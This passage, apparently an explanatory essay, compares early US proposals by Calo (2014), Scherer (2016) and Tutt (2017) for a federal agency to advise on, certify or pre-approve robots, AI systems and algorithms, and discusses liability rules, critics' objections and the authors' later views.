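# Early proposals for a US agency for AI or robotics: Calo (2014), Scherer (2016) and Tutt (2017)

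## Federal agencies and Ryan Calo's advisory robotics commission (2014)

Between 2014 and 2017 three American lawyers each proposed that Congress create a new federal agency for robots, artificial intelligence (AI) or algorithms. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wanted a small advisory commission. Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, wanted an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in his own name, wanted one whose approval anyone would need before selling dangerous algorithms.

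Congress creates a federal agency by passing a statute that specifies the agency's tasks, its powers and who runs it. Some agencies are advisory bodies, which supply knowledge but make no binding rules and punish no one. Enforcement agencies issue rules, grant or refuse licences and bring cases against violators. They can act ex ante, before harm occurs, by testing or approving a product, or ex post, after harm occurs, by penalising the people responsible. Private lawsuits also work ex post.

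Congress can put either a commission, whose several members vote, or a single director in charge of an agency. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which works for Congress, compared financial regulators of both kinds, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is led by a commission, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is led by a director.

Presidents can usually dismiss their appointees for any reason. For some posts, Congress has added for-cause removal protection, which lets the president dismiss the holder only for stated faults such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. An agency whose heads have that protection by statute is an independent agency. Congress has mostly given this protection to commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) says this keeps rulemaking and the judging of cases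 away from presidential direction and lets experts decide technical matters with less political pressure. The Supreme Court allowed the arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power rather than executive power. Calo, Scherer and Tutt all wrote while that decision was in force. The Court overruled it in June 2026.

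### Toyota and the borrowed engineers

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014), a white paper for the Brookings Institution, opens with Toyota drivers' complaints that their cars sped up without warning, sometimes with deadly results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency inside the Department of Transportation, found a mechanical fault: floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress told the department to look for electronic causes. NHTSA lacked the expertise to untangle the car's software from its hardware, so it asked NASA for help. In February 2011 Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". Calo argues that the government can't keep relying on NASA's engineers for such questions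 once driverless cars and delivery drones arrive.

Calo writes that NASA "was able to clear Toyota's software", but NASA's engineers claimed less. In *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), they describe searching more than 280,000 lines of code and testing six cars bought from owners who had complained. They found no electronic fault that explained the large accelerations, and they did not consider the electronics a likely cause. But they wrote that modern cars are so complex that no reasonable amount of testing can prove the software free of errors, so the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

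In October 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over the fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, the same model and year NASA had focused on. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code, testified that several defects in the throttle software could have caused the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). The verdict resolved little about the engineering, since the jury was split, Toyota strongly disagreed, and the company reached a confidential settlement before the jurors could add punitive damages. Still, Calo's paper came out eleven months later and does not mention the verdict.

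The episode supports Calo's claim that a safety agency was regulating software it could not read, but it is weaker support for his proposed commission. NASA put more than thirty specialists on the question for about ten months, and they did not fully resolve it. A small commission could have told NHTSA which experts to consult and warned LaHood that he was overstating the findings, but it could not have done the investigation itself.

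### Three properties of robots

The Toyota case alone would justify hiring some programmers at NHTSA. To justify a separate body, Calo has to show that cars, drones, surgical machines and trading programs raise related problems that officials would understand better by studying them together. He defines a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and then acts on the world. A laptop with a camera does not act on the world, so it is not a robot under this definition. He then names three properties that robots share.

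Calo begins with embodiment, describing robots as "software that can touch you". American law has tolerated much harm from the internet, including lost privacy and hate speech, for the sake of innovation. Calo expects it to be less tolerant once software can break bones.

Calo gives the most legal detail on emergent behaviour, which is useful behaviour the operator could not have predicted. Amazon bought Kiva Systems because the company's robots arranged Amazon's warehouses in a way no human would have chosen. But criminal and tort law assign blame based on what someone intended or could have foreseen. The artist Darius Kazemi wrote a program that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where he lives, many statutes would not apply to him because he never intended the purchase. With physical machines, there could be victims but no perpetrators. Calo concludes that people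 will use robots too much if they never pay for the harm their robots do, and may not use them at all if they fear unlimited liability.

The last property is social meaning. People react to robots somewhat as they do to other people, and soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot. The law distinguishes persons from things, and Calo expects robots to make that distinction harder to apply in areas such as punishment and damages.

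### Errors he blames on missing expertise

Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence takes over from a human operator in any respect. Commentators pointed out that cars with ordinary crash-avoidance systems fit this definition. The law would have put heavy obligations on cars already on sale, so the legislature had to repeal the definition and write another.

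Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan for drones in civilian airspace. When people raised privacy concerns, officials first answered that the agency's expertise was in safety, not civil liberties, and they took up the subject only under heavy outside pressure. Drone laws copied the FAA's definition of an unmanned aircraft, so they didn't cover camera robots that climb walls or that police throw into buildings. Calo says the FAA did not know what to tell Amazon about drone deliveries, so it said no.

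Calo's least familiar case is cognitive radio, a radio that picks its own frequency and power. Such radios would let many more devices share the airwaves. They could also drown out emergency services' signals, and a hacker could make one register its location as the mountains of Colorado when it was in San Francisco. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been studying them for ten years. Technologists at Berkeley and Microsoft told the FCC that safeguards were feasible, but existing spectrum users such as the Navy could reply that the risk of interference was still too high. Calo doubts that the FCC had the means to judge between them.

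Calo also gives an example of an agency moving too fast, to make clear that his complaint isn't about slowness. Some critics think the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them as a variant of keyhole surgery. When a robot glitches, the surgeons have to switch to operating by hand, which keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

Expert advice would help in some of these cases more than in others. Nevada's best supports Calo's proposal, because an engineer on call would probably have spotted the mistake. The FAA didn't address privacy because of how its officials understood their job, and an adviser can't change another agency's mandate. At the FCC, companies had paid enormous sums for their spectrum and had reason to call the risk too high whatever the engineering showed. Neutral experts would help there, but the companies' financial interests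 may have contributed as much to the delay as a lack of expertise did.

### The design

Calo calls his proposal a thought experiment. The Federal Robotics Commission would begin with "a handful of engineers and others" trained in mechanical and electrical engineering, computer science and human-computer interaction, working beside experts in law and policy. He points to the FTC, which employs economists and technologists as well as lawyers, as proof that such a mix can work. To recruit people who would otherwise stay in industry or universities he relies on a decent salary and the glamour of the subject. He lists six tasks:

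- pay for basic robotics research with federal money;
- attract skilled technologists who would not otherwise work for the government;
- advise other federal agencies, for example the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the SEC on high-speed trading and the FDA on medical robots;
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers;
- bring together industry, government, academics and non-profit groups, from the United States and abroad;
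- file friend-of-the-court briefs in cases that turn on complex software and hardware.

The commission would make no rules about the use of robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and would enforce nothing. Calo thought robotics outside factories and the military was too new for that. He saw dangers but no basis for specific rules, and he rejected the precautionary principle, under which the law would forbid a use of robots by default.

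Calo leaves out much of what a statute would have to settle. The word "commission" suggests several voting members, but he doesn't say how many there would be, who would appoint them, how long they would serve, or whether the president could dismiss them at will. He calls the body "standalone" without saying whether it would answer to the president, a department or Congress. For the FTC, by contrast, Congress specified five commissioners, Senate confirmation, staggered seven-year terms and a limit of three members from any one party, as set out in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). *Humphrey's Executor* was good law in 2014, so Calo could have asked for removal protection. His only provision for insulating the commission from politics is his call for "a neutral government body with deep expertise".

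One can partly defend the lack of removal protection, because half of the usual case for it concerns agencies that write rules and judge disputes, and the commission would do neither. The other half, that protection lets experts speak freely, applies in full. The commission's head might be dismissed if it told the FAA that it had misread a technology, or filed a brief against another agency's position. Calo also wants the commission to promote robotics as a research agenda and an industry, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality. None of its six tasks obliges any agency to ask for its advice or to answer it.

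### Objections

When Calo presented the idea in public before publishing it, people usually reacted with disbelief that anyone wanted another agency. He grants that agencies can be inefficient and that industries can capture them. But he regards that as a general debate about government with little bearing on robots, given that the US already has agencies for aviation, railways and broadcasting. He responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that rules can help it, citing Google, which lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably to be sure that its cars were legal.

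A more specific objection is that suitable offices already exist. Calo names three: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Congressional Research Service and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He concedes that they could do the work in theory, and that OSTP had for a time employed a serious roboticist, Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania. But he replies that if robotics becomes as important as cars or rail travel, scattering expertise over many offices will make less and less sense. He adds that an office that advises on standards, or advises only Congress, would look odd as a general adviser to everyone. This second argument is weak, because Congress would need a statute to create a new office and could instead use one to change an existing office's mandate. Calo also mentions in a note that one version of his idea would revive the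 Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency that Congress had closed.

Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer, responded to an earlier article of Calo's in an April 2014 column for *The Guardian*, writing that he could find no legal principle for robots that wouldn't be equally useful for computers. Calo answers that the law treats physical injury differently from other harm. If a word processor crashes and destroys an important document, the owner can't sue the manufacturer, because a doctrine bars claims for purely economic loss. That doctrine doesn't protect the manufacturer if a glitch injures someone. A federal statute also protects Facebook from liability for much of what its users post, but Calo doubts that it would cover a drone app that hurt a bystander.

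This is a good answer for physical machines, but several of Calo's own examples, including Kazemi's shopping program and the SEC's trading algorithms, are software. He stretches his definition to cover them by saying that robots act on the world "physically, or at least directly". He falls back on arguing that Doctorow's point does not matter much, because even if robots are only computers, they act without a human in between and few civilian officials understand them. That seems right as a defence of the commission, but it leaves much less reason to call it a robotics commission. Tutt would later propose regulating algorithms.

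Ronald Bailey made the libertarian case against the commission in Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* He accepted that Calo wanted no enforcement agency, but predicted that the commissioners would want one because officials seek larger budgets and more power. He feared that the commission would do to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. The comparison is poor because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a regulator from the start, and Bailey names no advisory body that became one.

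Bailey describes the commission's growth into a regulator as a subversion of Calo's good intentions, but Calo had included that growth in his plan. In answering the objection about existing offices, Calo says the country would want "the kernel of an agency that could eventually coordinate and regulate" robotics. The two disagree about whether growth would be bad, and whether Congress or the commissioners would decide on it.

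Calo cites the Federal Radio Commission, which became the FCC, as a historical precedent and dates it to 1926. Congress actually created it on February 23, 1927, according to the U.S. Code, with five members whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It was never an advisory body and was created to regulate the use of all radio frequencies in the country, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. Congress expected to need it for a single year, after which it would only hear appeals from decisions of the secretary of commerce, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission* recounts. In March 1928 Congress extended its powers for another year, and its successor still regulates broadcasting. The commission is therefore not an example of a technology agency that started with advice alone, as Calo would need. It partly supports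 Bailey's argument, because it outlived the purpose Congress first had for it.

Frank Tobe, publisher of *The Robot Report*, noted in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses, OSTP's coordination work and the US Roadmap for Robotics. Tobe thought that proceeding without them would waste an opportunity. The omission most weakens the case for the first of the six tasks, since federal planning and funding for robotics were already under way. It weakens the case for the others less, because a congressional caucus, for example, does not advise the FCC on whether a radio is safe.

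Tobe also said that nobody can regulate what they have not defined, and that the robotics community had been avoiding the question of what a robot is. Calo admits in a note that there is no consensus definition. An advisory body can work without one because it doesn't decide which products the law covers. But the problem would return if the commission ever became a regulator, which would need a definition, as Nevada's legislators found out.

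Andra Keay, who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, argued in Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014) that one central agency could never be enough for a technology with uses in almost every field. She still recommended a US Robotics Commission for as long as robotics was emerging. She suggested that it might be a division of NASA, whereas Calo had not said where in the government his commission would sit.

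### What Calo said later

Calo repeated the case in *Scientific American* that November, but he was less insistent in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), a survey of the field for newcomers. He still argued that a government without its own experts must either trust the self-interested word of companies or become unable to decide anything. But he now listed a standalone Federal Robotics Commission as one of several options, along with an advisory committee inside an existing department, a revived Office of Technology Assessment, a larger Congressional Research Service or OSTP, and technical staff for every branch of government. He also granted that the existing approach, which he had called "hopelessly piecemeal" in 2014, had advantages, because it leaves room for experiment and for differences between uses of AI.

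Calo had set out in that essay to describe the choices without prejudging them, so it should not be read as a retreat. He took a side again in January 2018, in written answers to the Little Hoover Commission, a California state body. Calo (2018), in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, called a standalone commission the most efficient way for a government to build up expertise. He now argued from cost, saying that it would be prohibitively expensive for every agency that encounters the technology to hire its own experts, while one commission could serve them all. He proposed a California Robotics Commission that would advise San Francisco on delivery robots on its pavements, the state's motor vehicle department on driverless trucks, and the courts on whether to buy AI systems.

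*Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger of losing*, an undated article from Stanford CIS, attributes to Calo a slightly larger role for the federal commission, which might also review computational systems to check that they operate within the law. Such reviews go further than any of the six tasks of 2014 and are the sort of step Bailey had warned about. In the same article, Calo still called it premature to write rules for AI and robotics. His promise to California, like the one in the white paper, was that the commission would make no rules, "at least not in the short term".

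## Matthew Scherer's agency to certify AI systems (2016)

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency with more power than Calo's advisory commission but no power to ban anything. It would test AI systems and certify the ones it found safe. A maker could sell a system without a certificate, but would then owe far more to anyone the system harmed. Scherer practised employment law in Portland, Oregon. He took up the subject after Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak voiced alarm about AI, according to Conn (2016), in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*

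### Why he thought AI hard to regulate

Scherer treats AI as a "public risk", the lawyer Peter Huber's term for a mass-produced or widely distributed danger that the people exposed to it can neither control nor fully understand. The public risks of the twentieth century came mostly from sources that inspectors could find, such as nuclear plants and factories. Scherer says AI development differs from these sources in four ways, each of which makes it harder to apply rules written in advance.

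AI development can be discreet, because people can write AI software in a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It can also be diffuse. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. It can be discrete, because separate teams can build the components at different times without knowing how anyone will combine them. Finally, it can be opaque. Mechanics understand how the roughly 30,000 parts of a car work together, but a company that builds a product on someone else's secret code may be unable to find a defect in it.

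Developing the most advanced models is no longer "discreet", because it requires very large data centres. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Scherer puts big technology companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion for the year. He partly anticipated this in 2016, when he noted that Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, and that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years. This was one reason he thought regulation was feasible.

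Lawsuits after the event are difficult because, as Calo had pointed out, blame depends on what someone could have foreseen, and designers often want their systems to do things nobody foresaw. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer tissue. It found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outlook better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted medical opinion. If a system keeps learning after its sale, a person it harms might have nobody to sue, because a court might treat what the system learned as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original maker from liability.

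A lawsuit also comes too late if people lose control of a dangerous system. Scherer distinguishes the loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from the loss of general control, where no human can.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer would leave choices about values to legislators, because voters elect them. These choices include how much risk the public should bear and whether soldiers and police may ever hand decisions to machines. He doesn't trust legislators with technical detail, which they have little time for. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls.

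Courts are good at establishing what happened in a single case. Lawyers can force a company to hand over its design records, and judges have long experience dividing blame among several manufacturers. But judges and juries see a technology only when it has hurt someone. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the cases likely to pay best, and either side can find an expert who will testify to almost anything.

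An agency can hire specialists who work full-time on one industry, carry out its own investigations and act before anyone is hurt. Congress can also shield it from political pressure, for example by limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. Scherer cites the Federal Reserve's governors and the members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as examples of officials with this protection.

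Scherer also has doubts about agencies. When a technology is new, the only people who understand it may be the ones developing it, and companies can pay them more than the government does. AI research has changed direction many times, so experts on today's systems may misjudge tomorrow's, and someone who knows computer vision may be unable to evaluate a program that handles language. Rulemaking is so slow that a rule may take effect after the product has already caused harm or become obsolete. Independence also distances an agency's officials from the public and its elected representatives. A presidential committee complained in 1937 that the independent agencies had become a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government".

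The doubts about expertise apply to certification as much as to rulemaking, because the agency's staff would have to judge every new system submitted. Scherer's design limits the harm from wrongly refusing a certificate, because the maker can still sell the product. But if the staff wrongly grant one, people injured by the product must prove negligence to get compensation.

### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

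Congress would state at the start of the Act that its purpose is to encourage AI that is safe and secure, that people can control and that serves human interests, and to deter the making of any other kind. The agency would have a policymaking side and a certification side, and the decision-makers on both would need education or experience in AI. A Board of Governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would write the rules and hold public hearings on them.

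Scherer calls the agency independent, but he doesn't say how many governors it would have, how long they would serve or when the president could dismiss them. Part III of the article names limits on dismissal as a way to insulate an agency, yet the proposal in Part IV includes none. Scherer wants to keep electoral politics out of decisions about particular systems, but a president free to dismiss the governors could press them to favour one company's product.

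The Board would define artificial intelligence and revise the definition periodically. The legislature would have to ratify each version, because the definition determines which products the agency may regulate. Ratification would prevent the agency from expanding its own jurisdiction, but it would also make the agency wait for Congress whenever the technology changed enough to require a new definition. Scherer himself defines AI as machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them, a definition he admits is circular.

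Makers would test their systems before applying for a certificate. The Board's rules would confine the tests to a closed environment, for instance by forbidding tests on networked computers, on robots, with access to 3-D printers or with computing power above a set threshold. Tests that followed the rules would be exempt from strict liability. The Board could change these rules immediately, then take public comments and vote on whether to keep the change. Closed testing limits the danger but reveals less about how a system will behave on public roads or the internet.

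An applicant would then hand over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The Board would publish its standards in advance, including those on the risk of physical injury, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of human control. The agency's staff would run their own tests before deciding.

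The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings or require particular safety procedures. A system certified for one use, such as driving cars, could go through a faster process for another, such as flying aeroplanes. New versions of a certified system would also get a shorter review, perhaps modelled on the FDA's review of generic drugs. That comparison is loose, because a generic has the same active ingredient as the approved drug, while a new version of a program differs from the certified one.

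Certification would mainly affect liability in court. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the system was uncertified, everyone who developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, whether or not they had been careless. They would also be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect full damages from any one of them, who would then have to recover the others' shares.

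If every company behind a certified system was insolvent, a victim who had won a negligence case could claim the unpaid amount from a compensation fund. The agency would run the fund with money from its fees or from Congress. The agency would also have to publish a report whenever a negligence suit over a certified design succeeded, like those that federal investigators write after plane crashes.

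Programs already in commercial operation twelve months before the Act passed would be presumed exempt, to avoid disrupting existing businesses and their customers. The agency could set up a separate process to review any that looked dangerous.

The last problem is how to treat systems modified after certification. A maker could lose its protection by supplying a distributor or retailer without a licence that forbids changes. Scherer still expects disputes, so a judge would hold a pre-trial hearing to decide whether the system matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, where it first departed from one. That point would divide the defendants with limited liability from those facing strict liability. This method works if a retailer rewrote the code, but it is much harder to apply if the system changed by learning from its user, which was Scherer's own example of why AI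 is hard to deal with through lawsuits. He doesn't say whether such a system would still count as the certified one.

### What a certificate would be worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system causes $10 million of harm a year and victims can prove negligence for 30% of it. The makers would owe the full $10 million without a certificate but only $3 million with one. The certificate is worth up to $7 million a year to them, so they should apply if testing, delay and disclosing their code cost less than that. If the system caused ten times as much harm, the certificate would be worth ten times as much, so the makers of the most harmful products would have the most reason to submit them for inspection.

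Victims bear the $7 million instead, and the compensation fund would not help them, because it pays only people who have already proved negligence. A certified maker also gains less from further improvements. Preventing another $1 million of harm saves an uncertified maker $1 million, but it saves a certified one only $300,000 if victims could have proved negligence for the usual 30% of that harm. The scheme benefits the public only if the agency's review prevents enough harm to make up for both effects.

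That depends on how well anyone can recognise a safe system. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on advanced AI, Weil, Arnold and Bullock call limits on tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. The choice Scherer described is still open. In August 2025 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared tort liability, immunity in exchange for governance measures, and no-fault compensation as ways to handle AI agents, according to MLex's *Report compares approaches for US AI agent policy* (2025). Scherer's Act combines the first two, though his certificate reduces liability without removing it.

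The incentive fails when a firm is too poor to pay the damages. If the maker in the example has only $1 million, it loses $1 million with or without a certificate and has no financial reason to apply. Joint and several liability partly fixes this, because a wealthy distributor would be liable for the whole $10 million and would probably insist on a certificate before selling the product. This does not help if the maker sells directly to users.

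The threat of liability also weakens when the harm exceeds any firm's assets. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether its system causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the damage beyond $50 billion. The fund would not cover that excess damage either. Scherer requires it to hold enough for the claims the agency anticipates, which suits a steady run of accidents better than a single disaster.

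Scherer concedes that if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk, the country might need a system like the FDA's for drugs, in which nobody may sell a product until the agency approves it. Tutt proposed such a system the following year. Scherer also lists milder alternatives, including compulsory insurance, subsidies for safety research and laws that force makers to publish their code.

### Danaher's objections

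John Danaher, a legal academic in Ireland, discussed the article before its publication in two posts for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In the first, he broke Scherer's account into eight regulatory problems. He thought the lack of a precise definition of AI was no great obstacle, since governments already regulate "energy", "medicine" and "transport", which are also vague terms. He was not very worried about unforeseeable behaviour, because the law already has forms of liability that don't depend on fault. He considered diffuseness and opacity the most serious problems, and doubted that countries would coordinate well enough to deal with diffuseness.

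In his second post for IEET, he called the Act clever but argued that it neglected difficulties Scherer had himself described. Joint and several liability gives a network of developers a reason to seek certification if they plan to sell their product. A scattered group might not plan to sell anything, and regulators might never find its members. This objection is now somewhat weaker for the most capable models, because training them takes a large company, but it still applies to people who modify or combine freely available software.

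Danaher also asked how officials could certify a system as safe if its own designers could not predict what it would do. Scherer gave a partial answer, though not in reply to Danaher, in a 2018 talk at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference. Doctors used the smallpox vaccine before anyone knew what a virus was, and regulators approve psychiatric drugs whose workings their makers don't fully understand. Testing can therefore show that something is safe enough without explaining how it works. This addresses concerns about opacity better than concerns about systems that keep learning, since a vaccine does not acquire new behaviour after approval.

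Danaher concluded that the scheme would probably be better than nothing, but that people who see AI as an existential threat would find little comfort in it.

### From certificates to crowdsourcing

Scherer soon became more interested in methods that did not rely on a central agency. In *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, he said he was planning a follow-up paper on self-regulation. Industries usually write rules that suit themselves, which he compared to a fox guarding a hen house. But he thought the leading AI companies were unusually willing to be open, and that industry standards might suit an economy that the internet was dispersing.

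By the time of his Atlanta Fed talk, Scherer was less hopeful about industry standards, which he said tend to be either weak or unenforced. He restated the certification plan and said "absolutely not" to an FDA-type system for AI, but added that he was not confident certification was the right approach. He also suggested crowdsourcing, which developed one of the alternatives he had listed in 2016. Makers would publish enough information for outsiders to judge the risks, and users, competitors and the public would report dangers to the government. He took the idea from the European Union's rules on chemicals and compared it to Wikipedia.

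He admitted in the same talk that his article had said little about industry concentration. The five largest American technology companies took in $556 billion in 2016, more than Argentina's gross domestic product. He thought governments could regulate such companies by scaling up existing agencies, but that scattered developers would be harder to regulate. By that reasoning, a conventional regulator is more workable than it seemed when he wrote the article, because the most advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies.

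Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), replied to Scherer at the Atlanta Fed conference, speaking for himself. He liked the use of tort law but expected fierce resistance to certification. When the CFTC proposed a repository for the source code of trading programs, the industry reacted almost angrily. Companies feared that hackers would steal the code, or that an economist who reviewed it would be working for a competitor a month later. Some also doubted that the agency could understand the code.

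Scherer's scheme is voluntary, so a company could keep its code secret and accept strict liability. But then the agency might never examine the systems whose code companies guard most closely. Scopino also thought that financial regulators were already becoming AI regulators, and that building up their technical skill would be easier than teaching finance to a new agency.

Scherer later led the workers' rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then became a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, according to the institute's *Matt Scherer*. His recent work is about the danger of a financial crash. In his 2026 essay, Scherer calls fears of extinction caused by AI speculative and says that errors are an intrinsic feature of language models. If he is right about errors, the agency he proposed could certify few of them for uses where accuracy matters. Part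 of his evidence is a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19%, but that study is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

On a conference call that May, he said he doubted that the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure would ever earn a return (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call*, 2026). The report he was discussing argued that taxpayers should not rescue the companies if their investments fail.

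## Andrew Tutt's agency to approve dangerous algorithms (2017)

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed banning the sale of certain complex and dangerous algorithms without pre-market approval from a new federal agency. The agency would have to find the algorithm safe and effective for its intended use, and the maker would have to take satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Scherer had reserved an agency like the FDA for catastrophic risks, but Tutt wanted one for everyday dangers too, such as a car that fails to brake.

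### Why algorithms, and why drugs

Tutt acknowledges a debt to Calo's white paper but wants to regulate algorithms rather than robots as such. He quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who called the power to injure people a salient but not essential feature of robots. Tutt is concerned that algorithms themselves have changed, and that the same one could some day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. Regulating algorithms would cover the trading and shopping programs that didn't fit easily into Calo's definition of a robot. But an algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can follow, and all software consists of them, so the agency would need a way to exempt nearly all software.

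Tutt is describing a change from algorithms that people write to algorithms that learn. IBM's engineers gave Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, more than 8,000 criteria for judging a position, and they set most of them by hand. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned its own criteria in 72 hours of play against itself and ended up about as good as the best hand-built ones. A programmer can find the mistake in a hand-written program by reading its instructions, but this may be impossible with a learned one. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers had several possible explanations but no ready way to teach it not to repeat the mistake.

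Tutt compares such algorithms to drugs. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. The body is so complex that chemists often can't predict a drug's side effects, and sometimes can't explain them afterwards. People are hard to predict too, but Tutt points out that humans evolved to understand one another and have no such advantage with algorithms.

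Like Scherer's 2018 vaccine comparison, this is a better argument for testing a product than for approving it permanently, because a company can change its software at any time.

### Three difficulties in assigning blame

Tutt expects lawsuits and criminal law to cope badly with learned algorithms, for three reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to measure an algorithm's responsibility. Courts have a workable standard for careless driving, but no equivalent for software. A self-driving car might cause a collision to prevent a worse one, and investigators would have to work out whether the cause was a fault or a design choice.

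It may also be hard to trace a harm to the algorithm. If a hiring program favours men, the cause could be a programmer's typing error, training data that reflects discrimination in society at large, or an unlucky run of applicants.

Finally, it may be unclear who should be held responsible for the harm. One company might write the code, a second might sell the data used to train it, and a third might have an employee confirm each decision before it takes effect. Someone else could then copy the resulting system and use it for a purpose that none of them imagined.

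Only some of these difficulties support the case for an agency like the FDA. Under Scherer's rules for uncertified systems, strict liability avoids the first, and joint and several liability eases the third. Tracing remains a problem under either rule, since a victim still has to prove that the algorithm caused the harm. Testing before sale has an advantage here because an agency can run a hiring program on thousands of invented applicants, while a rejected applicant sees only one decision.

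### The agency's powers

Tutt lists the powers from lightest to heaviest and thinks an agency with all of them may be warranted. At the light end the agency would set standards, starting with a classification that spares most algorithms any scrutiny. He offers this scale as one possibility:

| Type | Tutt's nickname | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
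| 1 | Grey box | Varies in its output, but people can easily predict and explain the variation |
| 2 | Black box | Has emergent properties that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave participants five minutes with both at once. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instruction, 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from how often they picked the real person.

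So language models reached Type 3 by early 2025. Tutt equates passing the test with having "reached or exceeded human intelligence", but the experiment gives little support for this. GPT-4o scored 21% without the persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. The test measures how well a system imitates a person in a short chat, which is different from being intelligent, let alone sentient. Today's language models also fit the definition of Type 2. It is hard to say whether any belongs in Type 4, because Tutt doesn't say how much human help a system may have while improving itself.

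The bigger problem is that the scale ranks algorithms by complexity, not danger. A self-driving car, which can kill someone, is probably Type 2 and would rank below a Type 3 chatbot that may do little harm. Tutt says the agency should concentrate on algorithms that are both dangerous and opaque, but it would need a second scale to find them.

The agency could also set performance standards. Besides one for cars, Tutt gives samples for trading and hiring. The maker of a trading algorithm would have to predict with 95% confidence how much its returns will fluctuate, and tell investors. This standard limits surprises rather than risk, since a very risky algorithm would meet it if investors knew how risky it was. A hiring algorithm must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, a figure Tutt adapts from federal guidelines for employers.

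Design standards would push companies to make algorithms explainable from the start. Liability standards would guide how blame is divided among coders, distributors and users, though Tutt leaves the content of those standards to the agency.

The agency could also set disclosure rules of varying strictness. The mildest would have outside organisations certify code or training data while keeping it secret. A middle version would require the maker to describe how the algorithm works, how well it works and which errors it is most likely to make, similar to the reports that companies file with the SEC. Under the strictest version, the agency could order a company to reveal technical details, overriding state laws that protect trade secrets.

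Pre-market approval would be the agency's strongest power. The agency would help applicants design studies to prove that their algorithms meet the relevant performance standards. It could attach conditions to an approval, such as allowing a cruise-control algorithm only on highways. It could also punish anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm or used an approved one for an unapproved purpose.

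### 265 million miles

Tutt's sample standard for approving self-driving cars would require the maker to show with 95% confidence that the algorithm will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The standard also requires fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. Tutt based both figures on American road statistics for 2012.

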